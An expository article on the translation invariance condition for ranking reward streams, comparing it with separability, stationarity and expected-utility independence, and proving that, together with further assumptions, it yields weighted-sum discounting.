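# Translation invariance: should adding the same reward stream to both options ever change a preference?

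## What the condition says

Translation invariance is a condition on preferences between sequences of rewards. It requires that adding the same third sequence to both must not change the preference between them. Economists use it to rank policies whose effects last for generations, philosophers to compare worlds with infinitely many people, and mathematicians to study an agent that collects a reward at every step of a long task.

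Suppose an agent prefers u = (10, 0), a reward of 10 this year and nothing next year, to v = (0, 11), nothing this year and 11 next year. It then learns that it will get another 20 this year whichever option it takes, so the choice is now between (30, 0) and (20, 11). Translation invariance requires the agent to keep preferring the first option. The extra 20 comes with both options, so the first still gives 10 more this year and the second still gives 11 more next year. But the agent now gets at least 20 this year whatever it chooses, which seems like a reason to give next year's reward more weight.

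### Streams and rankings

A reward stream is a sequence u = (u1, u2, u3, …) of real numbers, one for each date. It may be finite, like the two above, or infinite, and a finite stream can be treated as infinite by adding zeros after its last entry. The entries need not belong to dates. In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) attach them to "locations of value", which may be people or times.

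The notation u ≿ v means "u is at least as good as v". The agent prefers u to v when u ≿ v holds and v ≿ u does not, as with (10, 0) and (0, 11) above. It is indifferent between u and v when both hold, as someone might be between (10, 0) and (0, 12).

A ranking is a preorder if every stream is at least as good as itself and the ranking is transitive, meaning that u ≿ v and v ≿ z imply u ≿ z. A preorder may leave some pairs unranked. For example, the rule "u ≿ v when u is at least as high as v on every date" is a preorder that puts (2, 1) above (1, 1) but does not rank (2, 0) against (0, 2). A preorder that ranks every pair is complete. Lauwers and Vallentyne do not require completeness because they consider it hard to achieve, with infinitely many locations, in any plausible ranking that can be stated explicitly.

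The most familiar complete ranking compares streams by their discounted sums, u1 + δu2 + δ²u3 + …, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the stream (10, 0) has a value of 10 and (0, 11) has a value of 9.9, so an agent that discounts at this rate chooses (10, 0), as in the opening example. For endless streams, the sum is finite if the rewards are bounded, meaning they all stay within some fixed limits.

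Three other conditions on rankings often appear alongside translation invariance. Strong Pareto requires one stream to be better than another if its reward is at least as high at every date and higher at some date, so (1, 2, 0) is better than (1, 1, 0). Finite anonymity requires indifference when two dates swap their rewards, so (5, 1, 0) is exactly as good as (1, 5, 0). Discounting violates finite anonymity, since at δ = 0.9 these two streams are worth 5.9 and 5.5. Stationarity, which goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1960, requires that putting the same first reward in front of two streams leave their ranking unchanged. For example, (10, 0) must be better than (0, 11) exactly when (4, 10, 0) is better than (4, 0, 11).

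### The formal statement

Add streams date by date, so that u + w has the reward u_t + w_t at date t. A ranking satisfies translation invariance if, for all streams u, v and w,

u ≿ v exactly when u + w ≿ v + w.

The common stream w is added to both options. Because the condition preserves "at least as good" in both directions, it also preserves strict preference and indifference.

Discounted sums satisfy the condition because adding w raises both options' sums by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. In the opening example, the difference is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 before the addition and 30 − 29.9 = 0.1 after it. A rule that ranks streams by their lowest reward violates the condition. It ranks (1, 1) above (0, 4) because 1 is more than 0. Adding (5, 0) to both gives (6, 1) and (5, 4), whose lowest rewards are 1 and 4, so the ranking reverses.

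The condition alone does not rank any particular pair of streams. A ranking on which all streams are equally good satisfies it, and so does one on which less reward is better than more on every date. Lauwers and Vallentyne therefore treat it as a consistency condition, which extends a comparison made on other grounds from one pair of streams to another.

Some papers state only one direction of the "exactly when". *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) requires only that u ≿ v imply u + w ≿ v + w. The other direction follows in that paper's setting because the streams are all the bounded sequences of real numbers, so for every stream w, −w is also a stream. If u + w ≿ v + w, adding −w to both sides gives u ≿ v by the one-way rule.

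When rewards cannot be negative, −w is not available, so the argument fails. Suppose an agent cares only about its total reward, and only up to 10. If u is at least as good as v for this agent, adding the same non-negative rewards to both preserves this, because either u's total is at least as large as v's and remains so, or both totals have already reached 10. The one-way rule therefore holds. But the agent prefers (0, 4) to (3, 0), and adding (10, 0) to both makes it indifferent between (10, 4) and (13, 0). The two-way condition fails because (13, 0) is at least as good as (10, 4), but (3, 0) is not at least as good as (0, 4).

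If v is strictly better than u, the one-way rule makes v + w at least as good as u + w, so adding w can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. In a complete ranking, this is the only change that the rule allows. In an incomplete ranking, adding w can also rank a pair that was unranked. Anyone who works with prices, quantities of goods or other numbers that cannot be negative therefore has to state both directions of the condition.

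### Everything depends on the difference

Suppose again that every stream has a negative. Translation invariance is then equivalent to the condition that u ≿ v exactly when u − v ≿ 0, where 0 is the zero stream, with reward 0 on every date. This form is often easier to use.

If the condition holds, adding −v to both streams preserves their ranking, so u ≿ v exactly when u − v ≿ 0, where 0 is the zero stream. Conversely, suppose that u ≿ v exactly when u − v ≿ 0, for all streams u and v. Since (u + w) − (v + w) = u − v, adding w to both streams leaves their difference unchanged, and therefore their ranking too.

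The agent in the opening example therefore faces the same question both times, namely whether (10, −11) is at least as good as nothing. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, states the condition in terms of two pairs. A preorder satisfies translation invariance if, whenever u − v = u′ − v′, it ranks u against v the same way it ranks u′ against v′.

Let P, the set of acceptable differences, be the set of all streams at least as good as the zero stream. Then u ≿ v exactly when u − v belongs to P, so P determines the whole ranking. The zero stream belongs to P because every stream is at least as good as itself. P is also closed under addition. If d and e belong to P, then adding e to both sides of d ≿ 0 gives d + e ≿ e. Since e ≿ 0, transitivity gives d + e ≿ 0, so d + e belongs to P.

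Conversely, any set P that contains the zero stream and is closed under addition defines a translation-invariant preorder, with u ≿ v when u − v is in P. Transitivity holds because u − z = (u − v) + (v − z), and translation invariance holds because the definition depends only on differences. So preorders that satisfy the condition correspond one to one with sets of this kind.

The other conditions become statements about P:

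- The ranking is complete when, for every stream d, at least one of d and −d is in P.
- Strong Pareto holds when P contains every stream that is nowhere negative and somewhere positive, and contains the negative of none of them.
- Finite anonymity holds when P contains every stream with some number k on one date, −k on another and 0 elsewhere. (Since k may have either sign, this makes all such streams exactly as good as zero.)
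- Stationarity holds when d is in P exactly when (0, d) is, because the common first reward cancels out of the difference.

Translation invariance also implies that if u ≿ v, then −v ≿ −u, because both comparisons depend on the same difference, u − v. Lauwers and Vallentyne point out that Hamkins and Montero, two critics of their approach to infinite worlds, accept this weaker principle.

With two dates, P is a region of the plane. For discounting with a factor of 0.9, it is the half where d1 + 0.9d2 ≥ 0, and (10, −11) lies just inside. For the rule that compares streams date by date, it is only the quarter where neither entry is negative, so that rule leaves many pairs of streams unranked.

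An early draft of *On Multiple Discount Rates*, by Chambers and Echenique, gives an intermediate case. They rank x above y only if x has at least as high a discounted sum for every discount factor from 0 to 1, to find comparisons that hold despite any disagreement about the discount rate. This ranking does not settle the opening choice, because 10 − 11δ is positive when δ is below 10/11 and negative when it is above.

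The draft also shows how a few members of P generate others. A reward of 1 on the first date is better than nothing, and delaying something good cannot improve it, so (1, 0, 0) ≿ (0, 1, 0). Their difference, (1, −1, 0), is therefore in P. Since that stream is at least as good as nothing, it is also at least as good as its delayed copy, (0, 1, −1), so the difference between those two, (1, −2, 1), is in P as well. Direct calculation agrees, since the discounted sum of (1, −2, 1) is 1 − 2δ + δ² = (1 − δ)², which is never negative. Deriving a formula with weights from a set P takes further assumptions.

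### One condition, several names

The condition has several names because researchers in different fields adopted it for different reasons. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences or welfare into a collective ranking, it began as a claim about measurement. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, imagine a planner who ranks social states from the utility functions of finitely many people. Their axiom of "invariance with respect to individual origins of utilities" requires the collective ranking to stay the same when the planner replaces each person's utility u_i with α_i + βu_i, where the constant α_i can differ between people and the positive factor β is the same for everybody. The planner may then compare gains (whether one person gains more than another loses) but not levels (whether one person is worse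 off than another). The worst-date rule fails the condition because it compares levels.

Strictly, this axiom concerns a function from utility profiles to rankings of states, whereas translation invariance concerns a single ranking of number sequences. d'Aspremont and Gevers connect the two by adding strong Pareto and the requirement that the ranking of any two states depend only on people's utilities in those two states. It follows that only a state's list of utilities matters, so a single ranking of such lists determines how states are ranked under every profile, and that single ranking inherits the invariance. If anonymity is also required, the lists must be ranked by the plain sum of their utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers adapt this result from the mathematician John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1954) dealt with decisions under uncertainty.

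The factor β makes the 1977 axiom somewhat stronger than translation invariance. For example, an agent might rank single rewards by size, but only when they differ by a whole number. Its P is {0, 1, 2, …}, which contains zero and is closed under addition, so translation invariance holds. But halving all the rewards turns the comparison of 1 with 0 into a comparison of ½ with 0, which the agent does not make.

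Later work in social choice calls the version without β "translation scale invariance". Lauwers and Vallentyne show that it amounts to the same thing as adding a common stream. If a location has value 10 in one world and 5 in another, moving the zero point of its scale up by 3 turns the values into 7 and 2, just as adding −3 to both would. The justification differs, because adding real rewards changes the options, while moving a zero point only redescribes them. If value has no natural zero, nobody should object to that redescription.

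They call the condition "zero independence", which they credit to page 36 of a book by the economist Hervé Moulin, who used it to characterise utilitarianism for finitely many people. They cite the book, *Axioms of cooperative decision making*, as 1991, but library records date it to 1988. Page 36 is in the second chapter, *Social welfare orderings*, which is about how to rank lists of individual utilities. The chapter's main economic application is measuring income inequality.

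Jonsson and Voorneveld call their one-way version "additivity" and mention that several economists use weaker versions, with names such as "partial unit comparability" and "finite translation scale invariance". Chambers and Echenique (2018) used the 1977 name again in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, which applies invariance axioms to conflicts over discount rates.

Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, adopt the axiom from them in a form that mentions only indifference: if x ∼ y, then x + z ∼ y + z. This form is weaker in general, since a ranking with no ties between different streams satisfies it automatically. But the two forms are equivalent in Dong-Xuan and Bich's framework, where each stream x is exactly as good as some constant stream I(x), with the same reward on every date, and raising rewards never makes a stream worse. If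 x ≿ y, then I(x) is at least as high as I(y), and so x + z ∼ I(x) + z ≿ I(y) + z ∼ y + z.

A much weaker axiom allows only constant common streams, which add the same amount on every date. The worst-date rule satisfies it, because adding 5 on every date raises every stream's minimum by 5. In some papers, "translation invariance" refers only to this weaker axiom, so it is worth checking which common streams are allowed.

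### What the numbers stand for

The algebra is the same whatever a reward is, and the literature uses the word loosely. In Chambers and Echenique's draft, the entries of a stream can be consumption, units of utility, or money computed from the costs and benefits of a project. In *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026), they can be deliveries of goods, currencies or accounts at different dates. Jonsson studies Markov decision problems, in which an agent moves between states and each action yields a reward. He interprets the rewards either as amounts of a single good received by a consumer who lives forever or as the utilities of future generations. Dong-Xuan and Bich insist that flows of utility are fundamentally different from flows of money.

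The same person can violate translation invariance when rewards are measured in money and satisfy it when they are measured in welfare. Suppose the rewards in the opening example are money, the person must spend the money in the year it arrives, welfare in each year is the square root of spending, and next year's welfare is multiplied by 0.9. Then (10, 0) is worth √10, about 3.16, and (0, 11) is worth 0.9 × √11, about 2.98, so the person chooses the first. Adding 20 to this year's money in both options makes (30, 0) worth about 5.48 and (20, 11) about 7.46, so the person switches to the second. This violates translation invariance for streams of money. But the person ranks streams of welfare by their discounted sum, which satisfies the condition. The extra 20 is the same amount of money under both options, but it adds about 2.3 to this year's welfare under the first and 4.5 under the second.

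If the reward is welfare, an objector therefore needs a reason other than the falling value of extra money, and the obvious one is fairness. If the two dates are two generations, one may hold that a generation with nothing should take priority over one that already has 20. d'Aspremont and Gevers grant that a lack of concern for how utility is distributed is built into their axiom, and Lauwers and Vallentyne defend zero independence only to readers who already accept that value adds up across locations.

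The rewards may also be numbers that a designer gives a learning program to steer its behaviour, and these need not measure anyone's money or welfare. The practical question is then whether changing the numbers leads the program to a different policy, which is a rule for which action to take in each situation.

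## How it differs from separability, stationarity and expected-utility independence

Several better-known conditions also require an agent to ignore something its options have in common. Discounted sums satisfy all of them, so showing how the conditions differ requires rankings that satisfy one and violate another.

### Separability

A ranking is separable if the comparison of two streams does not depend on the rewards at dates where the streams agree. For example, if (10, 0, 7) is better than (0, 12, 7), then (10, 0, 50) must be better than (0, 12, 50). In general, let u and v agree on some set of dates, and let u′ and v′ be u and v with the shared rewards on those dates replaced by other shared rewards. Then u ≿ v exactly when u′ ≿ v′.

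Translation invariance implies separability, because replacing the 7 with 50 amounts to adding (0, 0, 43) to both streams. But separability does not imply translation invariance. An agent that ranks streams of non-negative rewards by √u1 + 0.9√u2 + 0.81√u3 + … satisfies only separability. It chooses (10, 0), worth 3.16, over (0, 12), worth 3.12. Adding (50, 0) to both changes the options to (60, 0), worth 7.75, and (50, 12), worth 10.19, so the agent switches to the second.

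The ranking is still separable. An extra 50 on the third date, when both options give nothing, adds 0.81 × √50, about 5.73, to each value and does not change the choice. An extra 50 on the first date adds 4.58 to the value of (10, 0) and 7.07 to that of (0, 12).

Separability covers additions only on dates where the options agree, while translation invariance also covers additions on dates where they differ. This is the only difference between the two conditions, because any common stream can be split into a part on dates where the options agree and a part on dates where they differ, and the two parts can be added in turn.

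### Stationarity

Stationarity requires that a ranking not depend on the size of a shared first reward or on the one-date delay it causes. Translation invariance also requires that the size of the shared reward not matter, but it doesn't restrict how delay affects the ranking.

Suppose an agent gives the first three dates the fixed weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4 and ranks streams by the weighted sum. Adding a common stream raises both sums equally, so translation invariance holds. The agent ranks (10, 0), worth 10, above (0, 15), worth 7.5. With a reward c in front of both, (c, 10, 0) is worth c + 5 and (c, 0, 15) is worth c + 6, so the ranking reverses, which violates stationarity. The weight halves between the first and second dates but falls by only a fifth between the second and third, so the agent is more willing to wait when both rewards are further away.

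The square-root ranking satisfies stationarity but not translation invariance. Putting the same first reward c in front of two streams multiplies each stream's value by 0.9 and then adds √c, so their order stays the same.

Economists use weights like 1, 0.5, 0.4 to model present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to rewards available now. Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, defines quasi-hyperbolic weights as 1, βδ, βδ², and so on. With β = 0.625 and δ = 0.8, they begin 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.32. She also states stationarity for streams of fixed length, which have no room for an extra date, by moving the shared reward from the front to the end. The preference between (c, 10, 0) and (c, 0, 15) must then match the preference between (10, 0, c) and (0, 15, c). The weights 1, 0.5, 0.4 violate this version too.

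An agent that applies these weights afresh each year will also fail to carry out its plans. In year 1 it prefers 15 in year 3 to 10 in year 2, because their weighted values are 6 and 5. In year 2 the 10 is available immediately and the 15 is a year away, so it prefers the 10, with weighted values of 10 and 7.5. Adding the same stream to both options changes neither choice, so translation invariance does not rule out such reversals.

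Yoram Halevy (2015) distinguished stationarity from two other properties, time consistency and time invariance. Time consistency requires the ranking of two options to stay the same as the date of choice approaches. Time invariance requires the agent to apply the same ranking at every date, with delays counted from that date. Despite its name, it doesn't involve adding a common stream. Chambers, Echenique and Miller cite his result that any two of the three properties imply the third. The agent in the example satisfies time invariance but violates the other two.

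Chambers and Echenique give a reason to doubt stationarity that also bears on translation invariance. If an agent likes smooth streams, putting the same reward at the start of both streams may make one smoother than the other and so reverse their ranking. They therefore require stationarity only for comparisons with a constant stream, and only when the new first reward equals that constant. Adding the same stream to both options can also reverse their ranking. For example, adding (4, 0) to (2, 2) and (1, 5) gives (6, 2) and (5, 5), so the smooth stream becomes uneven and the uneven one becomes smooth.

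### Adding the same amount on every date

Dong-Xuan and Bich list a separate axiom, "invariance with respect to a common reference point", which requires only that adding the same constant stream to both options preserve their ranking. The worst-date rule, which ranks streams by their lowest reward, satisfies this axiom because a constant stream raises every date equally. It violates the full condition, which allows any common stream. The rule puts (2, 2) above (1, 5), but adding (3, 0) to both gives (5, 2) and (4, 5), whose lowest rewards are 2 and 4, so the order reverses. Rankings by the lowest of several discounted sums, one for each plausible discount factor, can also satisfy the constant-only axiom and violate the full condition.

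Neither the constant-only axiom nor separability implies the other. The worst-date rule satisfies the constant-only axiom but is not separable. It ranks (2, 2, 9) above (1, 5, 9), but the two streams tie if the shared third reward is 0 instead of 9. The square-root ranking is separable but violates the constant-only axiom. Adding 50 on both dates to (10, 0) and (0, 12) gives (60, 50), worth 14.11, and (50, 62), worth 14.16, so the agent switches again.

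Leximin satisfies separability, stationarity and the constant-only axiom but violates translation invariance. It compares two streams by their lowest rewards, then by their second-lowest rewards if those are equal, and so on. For finite streams of equal length, it satisfies all three conditions, as well as strong Pareto and finite anonymity. It satisfies the three because a shared reward, whatever its size, never decides a comparison, and adding a constant leaves the order of the rewards within each stream unchanged. Yet leximin ranks (2, 2) above (1, 5), and when (3, 0) is added to both, it ranks (4, 5) above (5, 2), just as the worst-date rule does.

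*Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2010) pairs Milnor's result about the plain sum with a parallel one about leximin. For a fixed finite number of dates, if anonymity and strong Pareto are kept but translation invariance is replaced with an axiom called Hammond equity, the axioms single out leximin instead of the plain sum. Hammond equity applies when two streams differ on only two dates, and the same date has the lower reward in both. A stream that is worse on the lower-reward date and better on the higher-reward date must not be ranked above the other stream. So (2, 3) must be at least as good as (1, 9), even if the 9 is replaced by any larger number.

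Translation invariance and Hammond equity cannot both hold if more reward is better. Hammond equity gives (2, 3) ≿ (1, 9) and, with the dates swapped, (3, 2) ≿ (9, 1). By translation invariance, the differences (1, −6) and (−6, 1) are then both at least as good as nothing, and so is their sum, (−5, −5). But that sum is a loss on both dates, so it must be worse than nothing.

### Independence in expected-utility theory

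In expected-utility theory, the agent chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The independence axiom says that a lottery L is at least as good as M exactly when αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N, for every third lottery N and every α strictly between 0 and 1. In αL + (1 − α)N, the agent faces L with probability α and N otherwise, so it never receives both, despite the plus sign.

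If the square-root agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of its discounted sum of square roots, it satisfies independence but not translation invariance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets the option it chose or (50, 0). Choosing (10, 0) has an expected value of 5.12 and choosing (0, 12) has an expected value of 5.09, so the agent still chooses (10, 0). Independence holds because the agent gets the 50 only when it doesn't get the chosen option, so the 50 can't affect how much it gains from that option. When the 50 is instead added to both options, the agent switches, as before.

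An agent can also satisfy translation invariance and violate independence. Suppose an agent values a lottery by the lowest discounted sum it could yield. Adding the same guaranteed stream to every lottery raises each one's lowest sum by the same amount, so it never changes a preference. The agent prefers (2, 0) for certain to (1, 0) for certain. But it is indifferent between a coin toss that yields (2, 0) or nothing and one that yields (1, 0) or nothing, because both have a lowest sum of 0. Independence requires the agent to prefer the first coin toss.

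Translation invariance and expected-utility independence are connected if the agent mixes streams by averaging their amounts at each date. An equal mix of (10, 0) and (50, 0) is then the stream (30, 0), with no chance involved. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) calls the resulting axiom Quasi-Independence: if u ≿ v, then αu + (1 − α)z ≿ αv + (1 − α)z for every stream z and every α from 0 to 1.

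When the streams form a vector space, so that sums and multiples of streams are also streams, Quasi-Independence implies translation invariance. Suppose u ≿ v, let w be any common stream, and take α = ½.

1. Mix both sides with z = u + 2w. The left side becomes ½u + ½(u + 2w) = u + w and the right side becomes ½(u + v) + w, so u + w ≿ ½(u + v) + w.
2. Mix both sides of u ≿ v with z = v + 2w instead. This gives ½(u + v) + w ≿ v + w.
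3. By transitivity, u + w ≿ v + w.

In the opening example, u = (10, 0), v = (0, 11) and w = (20, 0). If u ≿ v, mixing both equally with (50, 0) gives (30, 0) ≿ (25, 5.5), and mixing both equally with (40, 11) gives (25, 5.5) ≿ (20, 11), so (30, 0) ≿ (20, 11). This is only the one-way rule, but in a vector space that rule is equivalent to the two-way condition.

Goodman and Lederman say that they do not use a version of zero independence, which is Lauwers and Vallentyne's name for translation invariance. Their main theorem, however, concerns all streams that take only finitely many values, and these form a vector space. Any preorder on them that satisfies Quasi-Independence therefore satisfies zero independence. The converse is false. The agent that compares single rewards only when they differ by a whole number is again a counterexample, since mixing two rewards with 0 can halve the difference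 between them.

A further assumption about risk connects averaging amounts with mixing probabilities. Goodman and Lederman derive Quasi-Independence from a one-way form of the independence axiom together with "ex ante indifference", which makes two lotteries equally good whenever they give each person the same expected value. If we apply ex ante indifference to dates instead of people, an even chance of (10, 0) or (50, 0) is exactly as good as (30, 0) for certain. The square-root agent prefers the certain stream, which it values at 5.48, to the lottery, which it values at 5.12. Applied to two people, the assumption makes an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) exactly as good as an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), although only the first lottery guarantees that the two people end up equal. Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that Quasi-Independence rules out egalitarian views that prefer the first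 lottery, and adopt it as a starting point.

Anchugina's central axiom, mixture independence, can be read in two ways. In her model, each date of a stream holds a lottery, and mixing two streams mixes their lotteries date by date. With some other axioms, this gives a weighted sum of expected utilities, in which the utility of money may still be a square root. If each date instead holds a number and mixing means averaging, the same theorem implies that utility is linear in the reward, and translation invariance follows.

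### When the options differ on finitely many dates

For infinite streams, economists often assume a weaker condition than full translation invariance. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2007) introduced "partial unit comparability", which applies only when the two options agree from some date on, though the stream added to both can be anything. The essay *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* states the same condition in plain English as "partial translation scale invariance". The "finite translation scale invariance" of Asheim and colleagues also restricts the added stream. It applies only when, outside some finite set of dates, the options agree and the added stream is zero.

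The extra restriction matters when rewards in the distant future affect how an agent weighs the near future. Suppose an agent compares only streams that agree from some date on, and uses a discount factor of 0.9 if their shared rewards eventually stay at zero and 0.5 otherwise. It prefers (0, 12, 0, 0, …) to (10, 0, 0, 0, …), by 10.8 to 10. Adding 7 to both streams on every date from the third onwards lowers the discount factor to 0.5. The agent now prefers the stream with 10 on the first date, because 12 on the second date counts for only 6. This violates partial unit comparability. The finite version still holds, because adding rewards on finitely many dates never changes the discount factor.

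Goodman and Lederman restate partial unit comparability with a different restriction, that the common stream must be zero wherever the options agree. This excludes exactly the additions that separability covers. They describe zero independence as a significant strengthening of partial unit comparability.

A rule can satisfy partial unit comparability but violate translation invariance when the options differ on infinitely many dates. Suppose a rule first compares the lowest level to which each stream's rewards keep returning, and prefers the stream with the higher level. If the levels are equal, it compares the streams only if they differ on finitely many dates, and then by the sum of the differences. Streams that agree from some date on have the same level, so the rule ranks them by that sum. Adding a common stream doesn't change the sum, so partial unit comparability holds. But the rule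 ranks (1, 1, 1, 1, …), with level 1, above (0, 5, 0, 5, …), with level 0. Adding (3, 0, 3, 0, …) to both gives (4, 1, 4, 1, …), still with level 1, and (3, 5, 3, 5, …), with level 3, so the ranking reverses.

This rule is not separable either. Suppose two streams both have 0 on every even date, while on every odd date one has 1 and the other has 2. Both streams have level 0, so the rule leaves them unranked. Raising the shared zeros to 5 changes their levels to 1 and 2, and the rule then ranks them.

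The table shows which of these rankings satisfy each condition on riskless rewards. Leximin here compares finite streams of equal length. The weights in the third row continue as 0.32, 0.256 and so on.

| Ranking | Translation invariance | Separability | Stationarity | Constant common stream only | Options agree from some date on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, δ = 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
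| Discounted sum of square roots | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weighted sum, weights 1, 0.5, 0.4, … | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Worst date | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Leximin | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recurring lowest level, then sum of differences | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

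## From the condition to discounted sums

Every weighted sum of rewards satisfies translation invariance, whatever its weights. If streams have a fixed number of dates T, the converse also holds, provided that the ranking is complete and transitive and has two other properties:

- It is continuous: if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as v, and the sequence approaches u, then u is at least as good as v.
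- It is monotone: a stream that is at least as high on every date is at least as good, and a stream that is higher on every date is better.

Any translation-invariant ranking with these properties has nonnegative weights a1, …, aT, not all zero, such that u ≿ v exactly when a1u1 + … + aTuT ≥ a1v1 + … + aTvT.

### The proof

The proof uses P, the set of streams at least as good as the zero stream. Since u ≿ v exactly when u − v is in P, we only need to find the shape of P. The notation a·d means the weighted sum a1d1 + … + aTdT.

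1. *Sums.* P is closed under addition, as the first section showed. So if d is in P, then 2d, 3d and every other whole multiple of d are too.
2. *Fractions.* Suppose d is in P but d/n is not. By completeness, d/n is strictly worse than nothing, so by translation invariance −d/n is strictly better than nothing. Adding n copies of −d/n makes −d strictly better than nothing, and d strictly worse. That contradicts the assumption that d is in P. So P contains d/n, and by step 1 it contains every positive rational multiple of d.
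3. *All multiples.* The streams 1.4d, 1.41d, 1.414d, … are in P and approach √2·d, so continuity puts √2·d in P. The same argument covers every other positive multiple. P is now a closed convex cone, meaning a set that contains its limits and all sums and non-negative multiples of its members.
4. *Half of the space.* By monotonicity, P doesn't contain (−1, …, −1), so it is not the whole space. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result about convex sets, then gives numbers a1, …, aT, not all zero, with a·d ≥ 0 for every d in P. Conversely, if a·d > 0, then a·(−d) < 0, so −d is not in P and completeness puts d in P. If a·d = 0, adding a small positive multiple of the stream a to d makes the weighted sum positive, so P contains streams as close to d as we like and, by continuity, d itself. P therefore consists of exactly the streams with a·d ≥ 0.
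5. *Signs.* A single reward of 1 on date t is at least as good as nothing, by monotonicity. Its weighted sum is a_t, so a_t is not negative.

With two dates, P is a half-plane bounded by a line through the origin, whose slope is the rate at which the agent trades one date's reward for the other's. If the agent is indifferent between 0.9 this year and 1 next year, the weights are 1 and 0.9, up to a common factor. With T dates, T − 1 such indifferences determine the agent's whole ranking. Strong Pareto makes all the weights positive, and finite anonymity makes them equal, which gives Milnor's plain sum.

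For endless streams, Chambers and Echenique use a different proof. They take streams whose rewards have a finite sum even when every loss is counted as a gain, and let U(x) be the first-date reward that is exactly as good as the whole stream x. Replacing x by its equivalent and then y by its own, with translation invariance justifying each replacement, gives

x + y ∼ (U(x), 0, 0, …) + y ∼ (U(x) + U(y), 0, 0, …).

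So U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y), and if U is also continuous, it is a weighted sum of the rewards. For bounded streams that do not tend to zero, this result also requires an assumption that rules out giving weight to a stream's limiting behaviour instead of its rewards on particular dates.

### Where geometric weights come from

The theorem doesn't require later weights to be smaller than earlier ones, or successive weights to have a constant ratio. Stationarity makes the ratio constant. Suppose all the weights are positive and let δ = a2/a1, so that the stream (δ, −1, 0, …) is exactly as good as nothing. Stationarity requires the delayed stream (0, δ, −1, 0, …) to be exactly as good as nothing too, so a3 = a2δ. Delaying again gives a4 = a3δ, and so on. With a1 = 1, the weights are 1, δ, δ², …, and the ranking is exponential discounting.

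Even then, δ can be 1 or more. Assuming impatience, meaning that a reward of 1 is better on the first date than on the second, makes δ less than 1. So does requiring the endless stream (1, 1, 1, …) to have a finite value, since 1 + δ + δ² + … is finite only if δ is below 1.

Hyperbolic weights, such as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …, also satisfy translation invariance. The argument that common rewards should cancel therefore supports hyperbolic discounting as much as exponential discounting, and choosing between them requires a separate argument about delay.

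Governments disagree on whether the discount rate should be constant. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, reports that the United States currently suggests a constant rate of 2% a year for evaluating public projects. The United Kingdom uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% from 31 to 75 years and 2.5% after that. If each UK rate applies to the years in its own band, a benefit of 100 in year 10 is worth more than 103.2 in year 11, because 103.2/1.035 is 99.7. If both benefits come thirty years later, the choice reverses, because 103.2/1.03 is 100.2. Both countries' schedules satisfy translation invariance, so adding the same benefit to both projects could not reverse the choice.

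Under the UK schedule, each extra year of delay reduces a reward's weight by a smaller proportion once the delay is long, a pattern known as decreasing impatience. According to *Decreasing impatience* (2021), any weights with this property are a geometric average of generalised quasi-hyperbolic weights.

### Koopmans and curved utility

Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted utility in 1960, and translation invariance was not among them. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out the version that Koopmans published in 1972, for bounded streams. It assumes continuity and monotonicity, and that a change in the first reward alone can matter. It also assumes stationarity and a form of separability called independence: the ranking of first rewards, of the first two rewards together, and of everything after the first reward must not depend on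 the rest of the stream. The resulting rankings compare

u(x1) + αu(x2) + α²u(x3) + …,

where α lies strictly between 0 and 1 and u is a continuous function that never decreases.

The function u may be curved, so the square-root agent of the previous section satisfies all of Koopmans's axioms. Adding translation invariance straightens it. Take a small raise h to the first reward and find a raise k to the second that is exactly as good, so that (x + h, y) ∼ (x, y + k). Adding (c, 0) to both gives (x + c + h, y) ∼ (x + c, y + k). In terms of u, the two indifferences are

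u(x + h) − u(x) = α[u(y + k) − u(y)] = u(x + c + h) − u(x + c).

The raise h therefore adds the same utility at every level of reward, and a continuous function with this property is a straight line.

Independence rules out any complementarity between the welfare of successive generations. Lauwers reports that Koopmans didn't think independence was realistic and adopted it to make the problem tractable. Translation invariance implies independence, so it is open to the same doubt. It is also open to further doubts about curvature.

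Neither set of axioms specifies the discount factor, and small differences in it have large effects over long horizons. Lauwers reproduces a calculation by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber of how much a dollar invested now must return to be worth forgoing. After 200 periods, it must return about $16 if the factor is 0.9862 and about $206 if the factor is 0.9737.

### Without the other assumptions

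Without continuity, an agent can rank streams by the earliest date on which they differ. P then consists of the zero stream and every stream whose first non-zero entry is positive. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies translation invariance, stationarity and strong Pareto. But no weights represent it, because the agent would give up any amount tomorrow, however large, for a penny today. The proof fails because P is not closed. The streams (1, −1), (½, −1), (⅓, −1), … are all in P, but their limit (0, −1) is not.

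The argument used completeness first to get the fractions and then to make P a half-space. Without completeness, the fractions can fail, as they do for the agent from the first section that compares rewards only when they differ by a whole number. Scale invariance, which requires that multiplying both streams by the same positive number preserve their ranking, restores the fractions and makes P a closed convex cone again, but P may now be narrower than a half-space. Every closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, so the agent has a set of weightings and ranks u at least as high as v exactly when u's weighted sum is at least v's under every weighting in the set. If each weighting puts all its weight on a single date, this is the rule that compares streams date by date.

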